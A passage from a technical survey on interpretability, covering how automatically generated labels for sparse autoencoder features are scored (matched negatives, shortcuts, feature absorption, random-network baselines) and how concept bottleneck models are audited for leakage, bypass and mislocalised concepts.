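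*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a real feature that is easy to mislabel in this way. It comes from a model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and it fires on sports statistics. Someone who looked only at the classes would probably call it "sports", because it is strongly associated with articles that the model correctly classifies as Sports. "Sports statistics" could also be wrong if the feature fires only when the rest of the article is about sport. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that a feature may respond differently to a snippet copied out of its article, because text outside the snippet can affect the activation.

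A score can miss the difference. Suppose a collection has 100,000 passages, of which 2,000 are medical, and 400 of those state a drug's dosage. A feature fires only on those 400. Its strongest examples are prescriptions and trial reports, and the language model labels it "medicine".

To score the label, a researcher samples equal numbers of active and silent passages. Only 1,600 of the 99,600 silent passages are medical, so a judge that recognises medical text perfectly gets every active passage right and 98.4% of the silent ones. In a sample with ten silent passages, there is an 85% chance that none is medical, in which case the label gets a perfect score.

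The table compares this label with two others, assuming that the judge applies each one perfectly. It also assumes that 3,000 non-medical passages, such as recipes, state quantities with units, as do 400 of the medical passages without dosages. The figures are balanced accuracies:

| Silent passages used as negatives | "Medicine" | "Quantities with units" | "Drug dosages" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
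| Medical text without dosages | 0.500 | 0.875 | 1.000 |
| Non-medical text with quantities | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

Random negatives barely distinguish the three labels. Exposing a label that names only the category requires negatives that belong to the category but lack the concept. The last row helps catch the opposite mistake, a label that omits a category the feature depends on.

Over the whole collection, the IoU of "medicine" would be only 0.2, because the feature fires on 400 of the 2,000 passages that fit the label. But the judge would have to read all 100,000 passages to compute it, and a small random sample contains too few medical passages to reveal the problem.

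The researcher should choose the matched negatives by their content, before checking whether the feature fires on them. Suppose another feature is a class proxy that fires on all 2,000 medical passages, but most strongly on dosages, so the language model labels it "drug dosages". If the researcher looks for negatives only among passages where the feature doesn't fire, she will find no medical ones, and the label will pass. If she instead chooses medical passages without dosages, the feature will fire on all of them, and the label will get 0.5.

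Testing active passages of every strength would also reveal this proxy, since only a fifth of them state a dosage. Testing only the strongest passages would miss it, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Scores with harder negatives

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, scored the same labels with random negatives and with harder ones, which were silent passages that activated a feature with a similar direction. One language model wrote the labels and another judged them. The AUROCs below are averages over 100 randomly chosen features per model:

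| Model | Random negatives | Harder negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

For Gemma-2-9B, nearly half of the advantage over chance disappeared. This fits the idea that many labels describe a neighbourhood of related features instead of a single one. We can't infer from it how many labels name a topic, because features with similar directions need not share a topic, and the judge may make more mistakes on difficult passages. Ma and colleagues search for sentences similar to those that activate the feature and use them as close negatives, which comes closer to holding the topic fixed. They report that this exposes biases in existing methods.

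Judges can also score well on some test sets without information about the concept. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2. The pipeline had centered most active passages on their strongest token, but it almost never marked the middle token in silent passages. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. If the marks in silent passages had been placed at random, the rule would still have scored 0.880.

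The judges probably did not use this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But a label's score means little unless it is higher than the score such shortcuts get. Chen also recommends comparing it with the score for a shuffled label, which is taken from another feature. On ordinary text without the shortcut, one judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the activations when it used the real labels and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones.

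A test meant to tell a concept from a topic should shuffle labels only among features on the same topic. On the dosage feature, "medicine" will easily score higher than a label about football, so "diagnoses" or "surgery" is a fairer comparison.

A feature's high score may also depend on which passages were drawn to test it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in detection scores came from stable differences between features. When they drew new passages from the same collection, the share was 18% for Pythia-160M and 7% for Apertus-8B. When they only reworded the labels, it was 82% and 93%. The judge therefore responds fairly consistently to a label's meaning, but a single draw of passages is weak evidence of which features have the best labels.

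Researchers often find features that supposedly detect reasoning by comparing reasoning with other text. The kind of text is then the class, and words that merely accompany reasoning will also separate the two. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* by inserting tokens into text and using a language model to help find counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that sparse features can favour simple cues that occur alongside reasoning in the settings studied.

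### One label for many features

Even an accurate label may fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analyzed 722 hand-labeled features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, an average of 3.07 features per label, and 82.1% of them shared their label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

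Some of this sharing is harmless. The 101 features come from two models and 18 layers, and two layers can each have a good detector of plural nouns. The annotators also labeled many features in the same conceptual area, so 82.1% is probably not typical of a whole dictionary. McCann expects language models to produce at least as many duplicates as people do. This is plausible, but the analysis of human labels can't establish it.

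More troubling, the annotators describe some of the "plural nouns" features in their notes as active in algebra, scientific text, or science and code. A feature that fires on plural nouns only in algebra depends on the topic as well as the concept. The label includes only the concept, so readers may wrongly assume that the feature fires on plural nouns in any text.

Detection scores measure how well a label predicts when a feature fires, so they don't penalise a label that several features share. McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which tests whether the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones. For a feature f and a similar feature g, the researcher collects pairs of passages, one that activates only f and one that activates only g. The judge uses f's label to rate how likely each passage is to activate f, and the score is the share of pairs in which the passage that activates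 f gets the higher rating.

Suppose f fires on dosages and g on diagnoses. The label "medicine" fits both passages and scores about 0.5, while "drug dosages" scores close to 1. The passages that activate g serve as the matched negatives. The method needs a suitable neighbour, though, and will not show that "medicine" is too broad if the features most similar to f all fire on numbers in recipes. McCann did not test the method with a language-model judge. He estimates that, with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it would take about 32 times as many judgements as a single detection score.

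### When a feature misses cases that fit its label

A feature labeled "harmful requests" may activate on only some harmful requests, and examples that activate it don't show which ones it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this by giving a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asking it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They left the label out of the prompt so that an inaccurate label would not lower the feature's measured sensitivity.

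In a sparse autoencoder with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had an automatic-interpretation score of at least 0.9. Only 82 of these (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. These figures contradict the blog post *automating interpretability with agents 2*, which cites the same study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. In the post's own review, 19 of 50 automatic explanations fell short, seven of them for insufficient sensitivity.

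Human raters mostly agreed that the features should have fired on the generated passages that failed to activate them. They rated 79% of these passages as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it. Average sensitivity fell as the dictionaries grew. The million-feature result covers only a minority of features, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when their examples were shortened.

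High sensitivity does not show whether a feature detects a concept or the broader category it appears in. A language model given 15 medical passages with dosages will write more of the same, and a medicine feature will fire on them as reliably as a dosage feature. The method could distinguish the two features if the prompt asked for medical text without dosages.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified one cause of missed cases. They found a feature in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most such words, but on "short" a separate feature fired instead. The "short" feature had absorbed the information that the word starts with S. Switching off the "short" feature made the model worse at naming the word's first letter, but not if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature.

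Absorption follows from training for sparsity. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activations for the word "short" are u + v. Separate features for u and v would both have to fire, with a total activation of 2. A single feature with direction (u + v)/√2 reconstructs the same activations with an activation of only 1.41, so the "starts with S" feature doesn't need to fire. This works because "short" always starts with S, and in general a specific feature can absorb a broader one when the specific concept implies the broader concept. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones.

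Since nearly all zebras have visible stripes, a "zebra" feature might absorb stripes in the same way. In the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs, a "stripes" feature that no longer fired on zebras would fire only on the 18 photographs of other striped things. A language model shown these tigers, shirts and sofas would reasonably label the feature "striped". With random negatives, the label would have a balanced accuracy of 0.95, although the feature would miss 98 of the 116 photographs with stripes.

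Such a feature responds to stripes in some classes but not in others, so it is neither a class proxy nor a concept detector. Its within-class AUROC would be 0.5 for zebras and possibly high for other classes, so an average over classes could hide the difference. The label "zebra" for the other feature would also be incomplete, because that feature now carries the information about stripes.

Absorption also complicates the use of harder negatives. Delisle and Tan choose passages where the feature does not fire but a similar one does, as happens with "short". A judge using the label "starts with S" will predict that the feature fires on "short", and the test will count this as an error. But the label describes the concept correctly, and the error comes from the feature failing to fire on a word that fits the concept. It is therefore worth reading the negatives that a label gets wrong before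 replacing the label.

To measure absorption, researchers need to know independently which inputs have the concept. First letters are convenient because a computer can check them. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers find the direction for each first letter, select the features that best detect the letter, and count the words on which those features fail. For a concept such as stripes, this would require instance-level labels.

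### Automatic labels for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the pipeline to Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score labels for 100 features per autoencoder. For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the randomized model overlapped with those for the trained model. The gap between randomized and trained models was wider for small models.

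These scores don't mean the labels for the random models were wrong. A random network still gives the same word the same input vector each time, so a sparse autoencoder can recover a feature for that word, and "the token mg" can be an accurate label for it. To check this, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with new noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

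The trained model did differ from the random ones in one respect, the number of different tokens each feature responded to. This number increased in the trained model's later layers, while features in the random models remained concentrated on one or a few tokens. A dictionary of features for individual words can therefore get a high average score, so a high score doesn't show that the model has learned either concepts or classes.

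A language model can still label a single-word feature with the name of a topic. If "mg" appears almost only in medical text, the model may label its feature "medicine", and that label will score well against random negatives, even in an untrained network. A more informative comparison would score trained and random models against matched negatives, such as medical text without "mg". The "medicine" label would then fail for both.

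*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises parts of the sparse autoencoder and leaves the language model intact. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. So even when the language model has learned useful concepts, a high score is weak evidence that the dictionary learned them in training.

### Descriptions based on effects and weights

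Better negatives improve the evidence about when a feature fires, but researchers can also describe what the feature does to the model's output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* includes intervention scoring, which tests whether a label explains the effect of changing the feature, and reports that this method accounts for features that other scores do not. In the blog post's review of 50 explanations, seven failed because the feature was best described by its output and the explanation did not describe it that way.

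*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) derives feature descriptions from the weights, without any example text. Multiplying a feature's output direction by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token gives each token a score for how strongly the feature promotes it. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the top tokens included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "cold". Most of these fit "cold" better than "kitchen appliances". A similar calculation with the feature's input direction finds tokens that tend to activate the feature.

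Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens, though this share depends on cut-offs they set at the median of one layer. To test the predictions, they switched off features and measured the effect on the top token's score. In 88–100% of comparisons, switching off a feature with a coherent group had a larger effect than switching off a feature of the same strength without one.

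Descriptions based on weights avoid random negatives because they use no sampled passages. But a label that fits what a feature promotes can be wrong about what activates it. A feature that fires on all medical text may promote "mg" because dosages are common there, so its top tokens would make it look like a dosage detector. Those tokens are evidence of what the model uses the feature for, but finding out what the feature responds to still requires matched passages. Top tokens also help little with features that track something broader than a few words, such as the topic of a document.

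A language model can propose several labels and look for evidence against them, rather than writing one label and scoring it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, an agent that proposes competing explanations, designs experiments for each, and revises them. This suits the dosage example, because testing a prescription with its numbers removed would help distinguish "medicine" from "drug dosages". Kim, Lee and colleagues caution that a language model still makes the final judgement in such systems, and its mistakes may go unnoticed.

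Their own system, *DECODE*, collects labels from three language models and scores from three methods, then helps a person sort features into five groups. In the first group, the label explains the feature well. In the next two, the label misses either a shared surface pattern or a shared context, such as the topic. In the last two, the feature itself is the problem, because it fires on unrelated examples or splits a concept arbitrarily with another feature. The person sorts a small set of features, and a classifier extends those judgements to the rest. Three experts used the system on 16,384 features.

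The dosage example shows both kinds of incomplete label. "Medicine" misses the pattern of numbers and units, and "quantities with units" misses the medical context. Agreement between language models doesn't rule out either mistake, because they may all see the same medical passages and write "medicine". Kim, Lee and colleagues recognise that the models' agreement may reflect shared biases, and add the scores as a further check. But if every score uses random negatives, that check won't rule out either mistake.

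### Labels that are supposed to name classes

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know which features are related to a class. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features of Pythia-70M that predict whether a film review is positive or negative. The method gives each feature an artificial copy that preserves its correlations with the other features but has no link to the reviews' labels. It selects only features that are clearly more useful than their copies, and aims to keep false discoveries below 10%. It selected 129 of 512 features.

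Enkhbayar describes the selected features as encoding genuine information about the task. That is reasonable if the information is about the class, but the test does not show what concept a feature detects. A feature that responded to praise for the actors could pass, and so could one that recognised positive reviews in general.

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, link features to classes during training. Their sparse autoencoder learns a table M with a row for each feature and a column for each class, where an entry near 1 assigns the feature to the class. The total of the entries is fixed, so the model can't assign every feature to everything. For an image of class c, training rewards a high value of

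s_c = (1/k) Σ_i p_i M_ic,

where p_i is close to 1 if feature i is among the k features selected for the image and close to 0 otherwise. If an image of a Siamese cat selects 40 features and the table assigns 30 of them to "Siamese cat", s_c is 0.75. This reward changes both the table and the features, while another part of the training objective keeps the reconstruction accurate.

They trained it on CLIP's representations of ImageNet photographs, and the table agreed closely with one they estimated afterwards from new images. This supports the claim that photographs of Siamese cats tend to activate a feature assigned to "Siamese cat". Photographs of other things may activate it too, because the table can assign a feature to several classes.

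The method is useful for removing a known class from a representation. Stępień and colleagues report better results on Targeted Probe Perturbation, a test of such edits. That result deserves less weight than the agreement between the tables, because Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the test failed several reliability checks at its standard settings, and advised against using it to evaluate sparse autoencoders.

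The labels in *ClasSAE* are justified as long as they remain class names. A feature assigned to both "zebra" and "tiger" may respond to stripes or to large animals in grass, and class-level labels can't separate the two. Training also pushes the features towards the classes, so finding one for every breed of cat is little evidence of how the original network organises its information. To rename a "Siamese cat" feature "blue eyes", a researcher would have to show that it responds to blue eyes in other cats and stops responding when a Siamese cat closes its eyes.

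## Audit a concept bottleneck model

The designers of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) choose named concepts first, then train one score for each. Someone who reads a score of 0.9 for "curved beak" in a bird model will assume that the model detected a curved beak and used this score and the others to predict the species. This assumption can fail in two ways. The class prediction may bypass the scores and use information from elsewhere in the model, or the scores themselves may carry cues to the class, so that "curved beak" is high because the whole bird looks like a curlew. Class accuracy and concept accuracy can be excellent in both cases.

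### Training modes and concept embeddings

A CBM has a concept encoder g, which turns an image into scores, and a label predictor f, which turns the scores into a class. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and fits f on the true concept labels, then joins the two.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f on the scores that g produces.
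- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the class loss plus a multiple of the concept loss.

Independent training does not use g's scores to train f, so f cannot learn to exploit their peculiarities. Sequential training does use them, so f can, and in joint training the class loss also changes the scores themselves. Suppose crows and ravens have the same labels on a short concept list that includes "black wings". Joint training can give crows a score of 0.98 for this concept and ravens 0.85. Both scores round to "present", so concept accuracy stays perfect, but f can now separate the species by a difference that has nothing to do with wings. The average concept loss (the negative logarithm of the score) is only 0.07 higher than if both species scored 0.98. The class loss can fall by up to 0.69, which is the loss from guessing between two equally common species.

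A concept embedding model (CEM), which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues introduced in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), passes more than the scores to f. For each concept it computes two lists of numbers from the image, an "active" and an "inactive" embedding, and mixes them in proportion to the score p:

p × active + (1 − p) × inactive.

The label predictor f receives a mixture of two embeddings for each concept. In the concept embedding model (CEM) that Saralajew and colleagues audited, each embedding has 16 numbers, so f receives 1,792 numbers, while a user can see 112 scores. Correcting a concept replaces its mixture with one of the two embeddings, but both come from the same image and either can contain information about the species.

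### The first signs of trouble

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues raised the problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), a year after the first CBMs. They used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a score, and showed examples where the maps for wing pattern and leg colour covered the whole bird. According to the summary in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), joint and sequential training tended to put extra information about the image into the scores. Even after independent training, the scores often did not depend on meaningful parts of the image.

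In the same year, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, let a label predictor exploit information about the class or about other concepts. Saralajew and colleagues point out that rounding the scores to 0 or 1 does not help with class-level labels, because each species in CUB has a unique list of concepts. Rounding would erase the difference between 0.98 and 0.85, but the resulting list of 0s and 1s can still identify the species. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 200 species, and a CUB model gives 112.

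### What leakage measures

Researchers call this extra information leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds. Write C_i for the true label of concept i, Ĉ_i for the model's representation of it, and I(A; B) for the number of bits that A gives about B. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),

and inter-concept leakage when

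I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) for another concept j.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) turns these into scores that start at zero:

CTL_i = max(0, (I(Ĉ_i; Y) − I(C_i; Y)) / H(Y))

ICL_ij = max(0, (I(Ĉ_i; Ĉ_j) − I(C_i; C_j)) / √(H(Ĉ_i) H(Ĉ_j)))

The second formula compares two predicted concepts, where Espinosa Zarlenga compares a predicted concept with a true one.

Task leakage depends on the labels as well as the model. Suppose half of the species are red in 90% of their photographs and the other half in 10%. If a model identifies the species perfectly and outputs its usual colour as the concept score, the score carries 1 bit of information about the species. With instance-level labels, the true colour carries only 0.53 bits, so the task leakage is 0.47 bits. After a majority vote within each species, the label also carries 1 bit and the leakage is zero, although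 the score is still a pure class proxy. A genuine detector can also leak, for instance if its "yellow breast" score separates lemon from orange-yellow, which a yes-or-no label cannot do.

A model can also have low leakage when it bypasses its concepts completely. Skirzyński and colleagues measured both quantities for four kinds of bottleneck on their cartoon robots, with one training run each. Average task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.108 for a probabilistic CBM, which represents its uncertainty about each concept. It was only 0.002 for an energy-based CBM, which predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so training did not push its concept scores to carry class information.

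### Does the prediction go through the scores?

To test for a bypass, Saralajew and colleagues kept only a trained model's scores and fitted a new linear classifier to predict the species from them. The bypass gap is the accuracy of the model's own predictions minus the accuracy of this probe. They trained each model on CUB with three random seeds:

| Model and labels | Model's own predictions | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Bypass gap |
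|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 |
| CEM, instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 15.3 |
| Joint CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 3.6 |
| Joint CBM, instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | 1.0 |

Part of a gap may arise only because the new probe is worse than the model's own label predictor. This probably explains the 3.6-point gap for the ordinary CBM, which by definition predicts the class only from the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues allow for this possibility but could not separate it from a real bypass in the CBM. For the CEM, they could separate the two by fitting the same kind of probe to the embeddings. That probe reached 75.0% accuracy with class-level labels and 68.6% with instance-level labels, both close to the model's own accuracy. The embeddings therefore hold the class information missing from the scores. The difference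 between the two probes, 5.3 points with class-level labels and 16.3 with instance-level labels, is a cleaner estimate of what the CEM's scores leave out.

With instance-level labels, rounding the CEM's scores lowers accuracy by 13.5 points, so their exact values contain a good deal of class information. Rounding barely lowers accuracy with class-level labels, as expected if the rounded scores already reproduce a species' concept list.

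Saralajew and colleagues also rounded the CEM's scores for each photograph and found the species whose official list matched them most closely. On average, the scores differed from the closest list in only 3.9 of 112 concepts, and the species was correct 70.5% of the time. At the 82% agreement reported earlier, a worker's answers differ from the official list in about 20 concepts. The comparison somewhat favours the CEM, because its scores are compared with the closest list even when that list belongs to the wrong species. Still, the scores look more like a list for a species than a description of one bird.

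The audit therefore has to measure both the bypass gap and how well a probe can recover the class from the scores. The joint CBM hardly bypasses its scores, yet a probe can recover 69% of species from them, compared with a reference of 37.5% from the workers' own answers.

### How class cues enter the scores

According to Saralajew and colleagues, four design choices can let class information into the scores. The features may cover the whole image, all concepts may share one set of features, the overall strength of the features may raise many scores at once, and the class loss may shape the scores during training. They compared most of these choices by building variants of a single model. Each variant computes a score at every position in the image and keeps the highest. A linear probe then predicts the species from the final scores. No variant can bypass its scores, so the probe measures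 how much class information they contain.

The most important choice was the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a feature. ResNet50, a standard image network, combines information from most or all of the image. BagNet is a similar network whose features each depend on one small square patch. On an image 224 pixels wide, a patch of 33 by 33 pixels covers about 2% of the area. With class-level labels, the results were:

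| Features | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33-pixel patches | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17-pixel patches | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9-pixel patches | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33-pixel patches | Concepts and class jointly | 70.6% | 55.0% |

ResNet50's scores identify 72% of species even though its training included no class loss. This is possible because the concept labels are assigned by class and together indicate the species, so a network that learns all 112 of them has in effect learned to classify birds.

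Removing improper cues explains only part of the fall in species accuracy from 72% to 16%. Concept accuracy also falls, since a 9-pixel patch cannot show the shape of a wing, and less accurate concept scores would lower species accuracy even in a model that used no improper cues. The step from ResNet50 to 33-pixel patches is the most informative, because species accuracy drops by 29 points and concept accuracy by only five. Saralajew and colleagues add that replacing the network may change more than its receptive field and that they did not test every combination of choices. They regard the results as evidence of where class information enters, not as an exact measure of how much each choice contributes.

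Joint training raised the accuracy of predicting species from the patch model's scores from 43% to 55%, but lowered the model's concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. Concept AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, also fell from 0.83 to 0.72, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy. The class loss trained the scores to separate species, which made them worse at detecting the concepts they are named for.

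Sharing features between concepts lowered concept accuracy from 95.8% to 82.5% with ResNet50 and also lowered the class information in the scores. In these variants, a score measures only the angle between the image's features and a concept's direction, so one shared set of features cannot match several concepts well at the same position.

The evidence about feature strength comes from a separate experiment on an ordinary CBM, where a concept's score is the product of the features' length, the length of the concept's weights, and the cosine of the angle between them. The two lengths together explained 99.7% of the variation in scores. Fixing both lengths barely changed concept accuracy (82.8% before, 81.6% after) but cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the lengths carry class information. However, fixing the lengths also confined scores to between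 −1 and 1, which may have given the label predictor too little range to train well.

CUB's labels are noisy, so it is hard to say how much class information the scores would contain if they expressed only the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) avoids this problem by using MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm holding simple objects, in which every property has an exact label. The class was the object's shape, and the concepts were other properties that say little about shape. All the models predicted the concepts perfectly. Two models that passed only yes-or-no concepts to the label predictor got 24.2% of shapes right, while an ordinary CBM got 99.9%. Most of the ordinary CBM's class accuracy therefore came from information that the concepts do not express.

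### Why the head stands in for the tail

The model with 33-pixel patches, separate features for each concept and concept-only training closes all four routes. Its species accuracy of 43% is near the 37.5% reference, but this doesn't show that its scores contain exactly what the concepts express, because a similar amount of information can come from the wrong place.

Each score comes from a single patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether that patch lay near the body part the concept describes. They counted a hit if the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the part's marked location. They checked only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted, so the test does not cover false positives.

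| Part the concept describes | Hits with class-level labels | Hits with instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The pattern arises because the labels are class-level, so every crow is labeled "black tail", even when a branch hides its tail. During training, a patch that identifies a crow by its head predicts this label at least as well as a patch showing the tail, and heads are usually visible. With instance-level labels, two crows whose heads look the same may have different tail labels, so the head alone can't always predict the label. The ratio of head hits to body hits accordingly fell from 4.4 to 1.3.

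Instance-level labels helped less than this ratio suggests. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a patch chosen at random would do about as well on tails and legs. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the patch was closer to its own part than to another part with the same attribute, such as a yellow wing and a yellow breast. It was closer 51.9% of the time with class-level labels and 56.9% with instance-level labels (chance is 50%).

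### Blurring the part

Ordinary CBMs and CEMs do not tie a score to one patch, but anyone can hide a part of the bird and see whether the score falls. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that each concept describes, and compared the effect with blurring a random region or an unrelated part. Subtracting their reported differences gives the middle two rows:

| Effect with class-level labels | Patch model | CEM |
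|---|---|---|
| Fall in score, concept's own part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Fall in score, random region | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Fall in score, unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Change of predicted species, concept's own part | 29.1% | 19.4% |

Saralajew and colleagues advise against comparing the columns directly because the models use different networks, image crops and score scales (−1 to 1 for the patch model, 0 to 1 for the CEM). In the CEM's column, removing the wing lowers the score for a wing concept barely more than removing another part does, and only 0.017 more than a random mask does. Yet blurring the part a concept names changes the predicted species in about a fifth of cases, and the concept scores don't show why.

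How far the CEM's scores fall depends partly on the scale. The scores are probabilities, and a probability near 1 hardly moves even when the evidence for it weakens a lot. If the odds for "black wings" drop from 400 to 1 to 50 to 1, the score falls by only 0.017. Reporting the change in log-odds would remove this problem. Reporting how often a random mask changes the predicted species would also help, since blurring any part of a bird might change the prediction.

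The patch model responds strongly to blurring, mostly of the head. Blurring the head lowered its scores by 0.755 and changed the predicted species in 49.4% of cases, compared with 0.135 and 13.9% for blurring other parts. Its scores do depend on local evidence, but that evidence often comes from the wrong part.

Three other groups had looked for the same fault in different ways. Saralajew and colleagues summarise their results:

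- Huang, Song and colleagues, in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), checked whether the peak of each concept's activation map lay near the right part. Most concepts of standard CBMs failed with all eight networks they tried.
- Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2025), masked regions of CUB photographs. For CEMs and probabilistic CBMs, concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points whether the masked region was relevant or not.
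- Jeon, Lee and colleagues, in *Locality-Aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), deleted the concept's region in models trained without concept labels. The scores kept 87–90% of their value.

These tests have different weaknesses. A map can peak over the beak without depending on it, because each position in a deep network's map may contain information from the whole image. Saralajew and colleagues used small patches to rule this out. Accuracy after masking is a coarse measure, since a score can fall from 0.99 to 0.6 and still count as correct. The share of the score that remains after masking is also coarse when probabilities are near 1. All of the tests showed little dependence on the relevant part, which is stronger evidence than any one result.

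### Concepts that a language model proposes

Hand-labeling concepts is expensive, so many recent bottlenecks ask a language model to list features of each class. A vision–language model such as CLIP then scores how well each phrase matches a photograph. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found that the lists for CUB included features a photograph can't show, such as "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10". If a score for a bird's voice helps classify photographs, it must be tracking the species or something correlated with it.

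*VLG-CBM* (2024) adds an object detector that labels individual images by checking each one for the proposed concepts. However, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that leakage remains because the labeling depends on the class. If the detector checks for "curved beak" only in photographs of species for which the language model listed it, every other species is labeled "absent", even if its beak is curved.

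Without any true concept labels, the leakage formulas above are missing one of their terms. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes leakage as much harder to reduce in this setting. In its simulated example, leakage makes one concept score a function of another. A linear model that used both scores explained 94% of the variation in the output, so the redundant score made the explanation look better than it was.

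### Random words as a baseline

If a bottleneck's accuracy comes from its concepts, replacing them with irrelevant or meaningless ones should greatly reduce that accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Bottlenecks with linear encoders classified more than 85% of images correctly, whether their concepts were terms from Roman law or random strings such as "yeoxs".

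The explanation is simple algebra. Let h be the d numbers that an image network computes for a photograph. A linear encoder computes K scores W_c h, and a linear label predictor computes W_f W_c h. The two matrices multiply into one, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier of h. If the scores preserve all d dimensions, which requires K ≥ d, some matrix W_c⁺ satisfies W_c⁺ W_c h = h for every h. For any classifier W, the choice W_f = W W_c⁺ then gives

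W_f W_c h = W h.

Such a bottleneck can match any linear classifier, whatever its concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues' random list had 2,500 strings, more than the 2,048 numbers that ResNet-50 computes. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) describes the same effect when the number of concepts approaches d. It gives the example of a model that recognises cats by "body paint" and "doors".

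Tapli and colleagues insert a non-linear step into the encoder so that the matrices no longer merge. Using random words as concepts then lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. But even with sensible concepts, accuracy is 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same features. Training the label predictor to imitate that classifier raises the model's accuracy to 85.5%.

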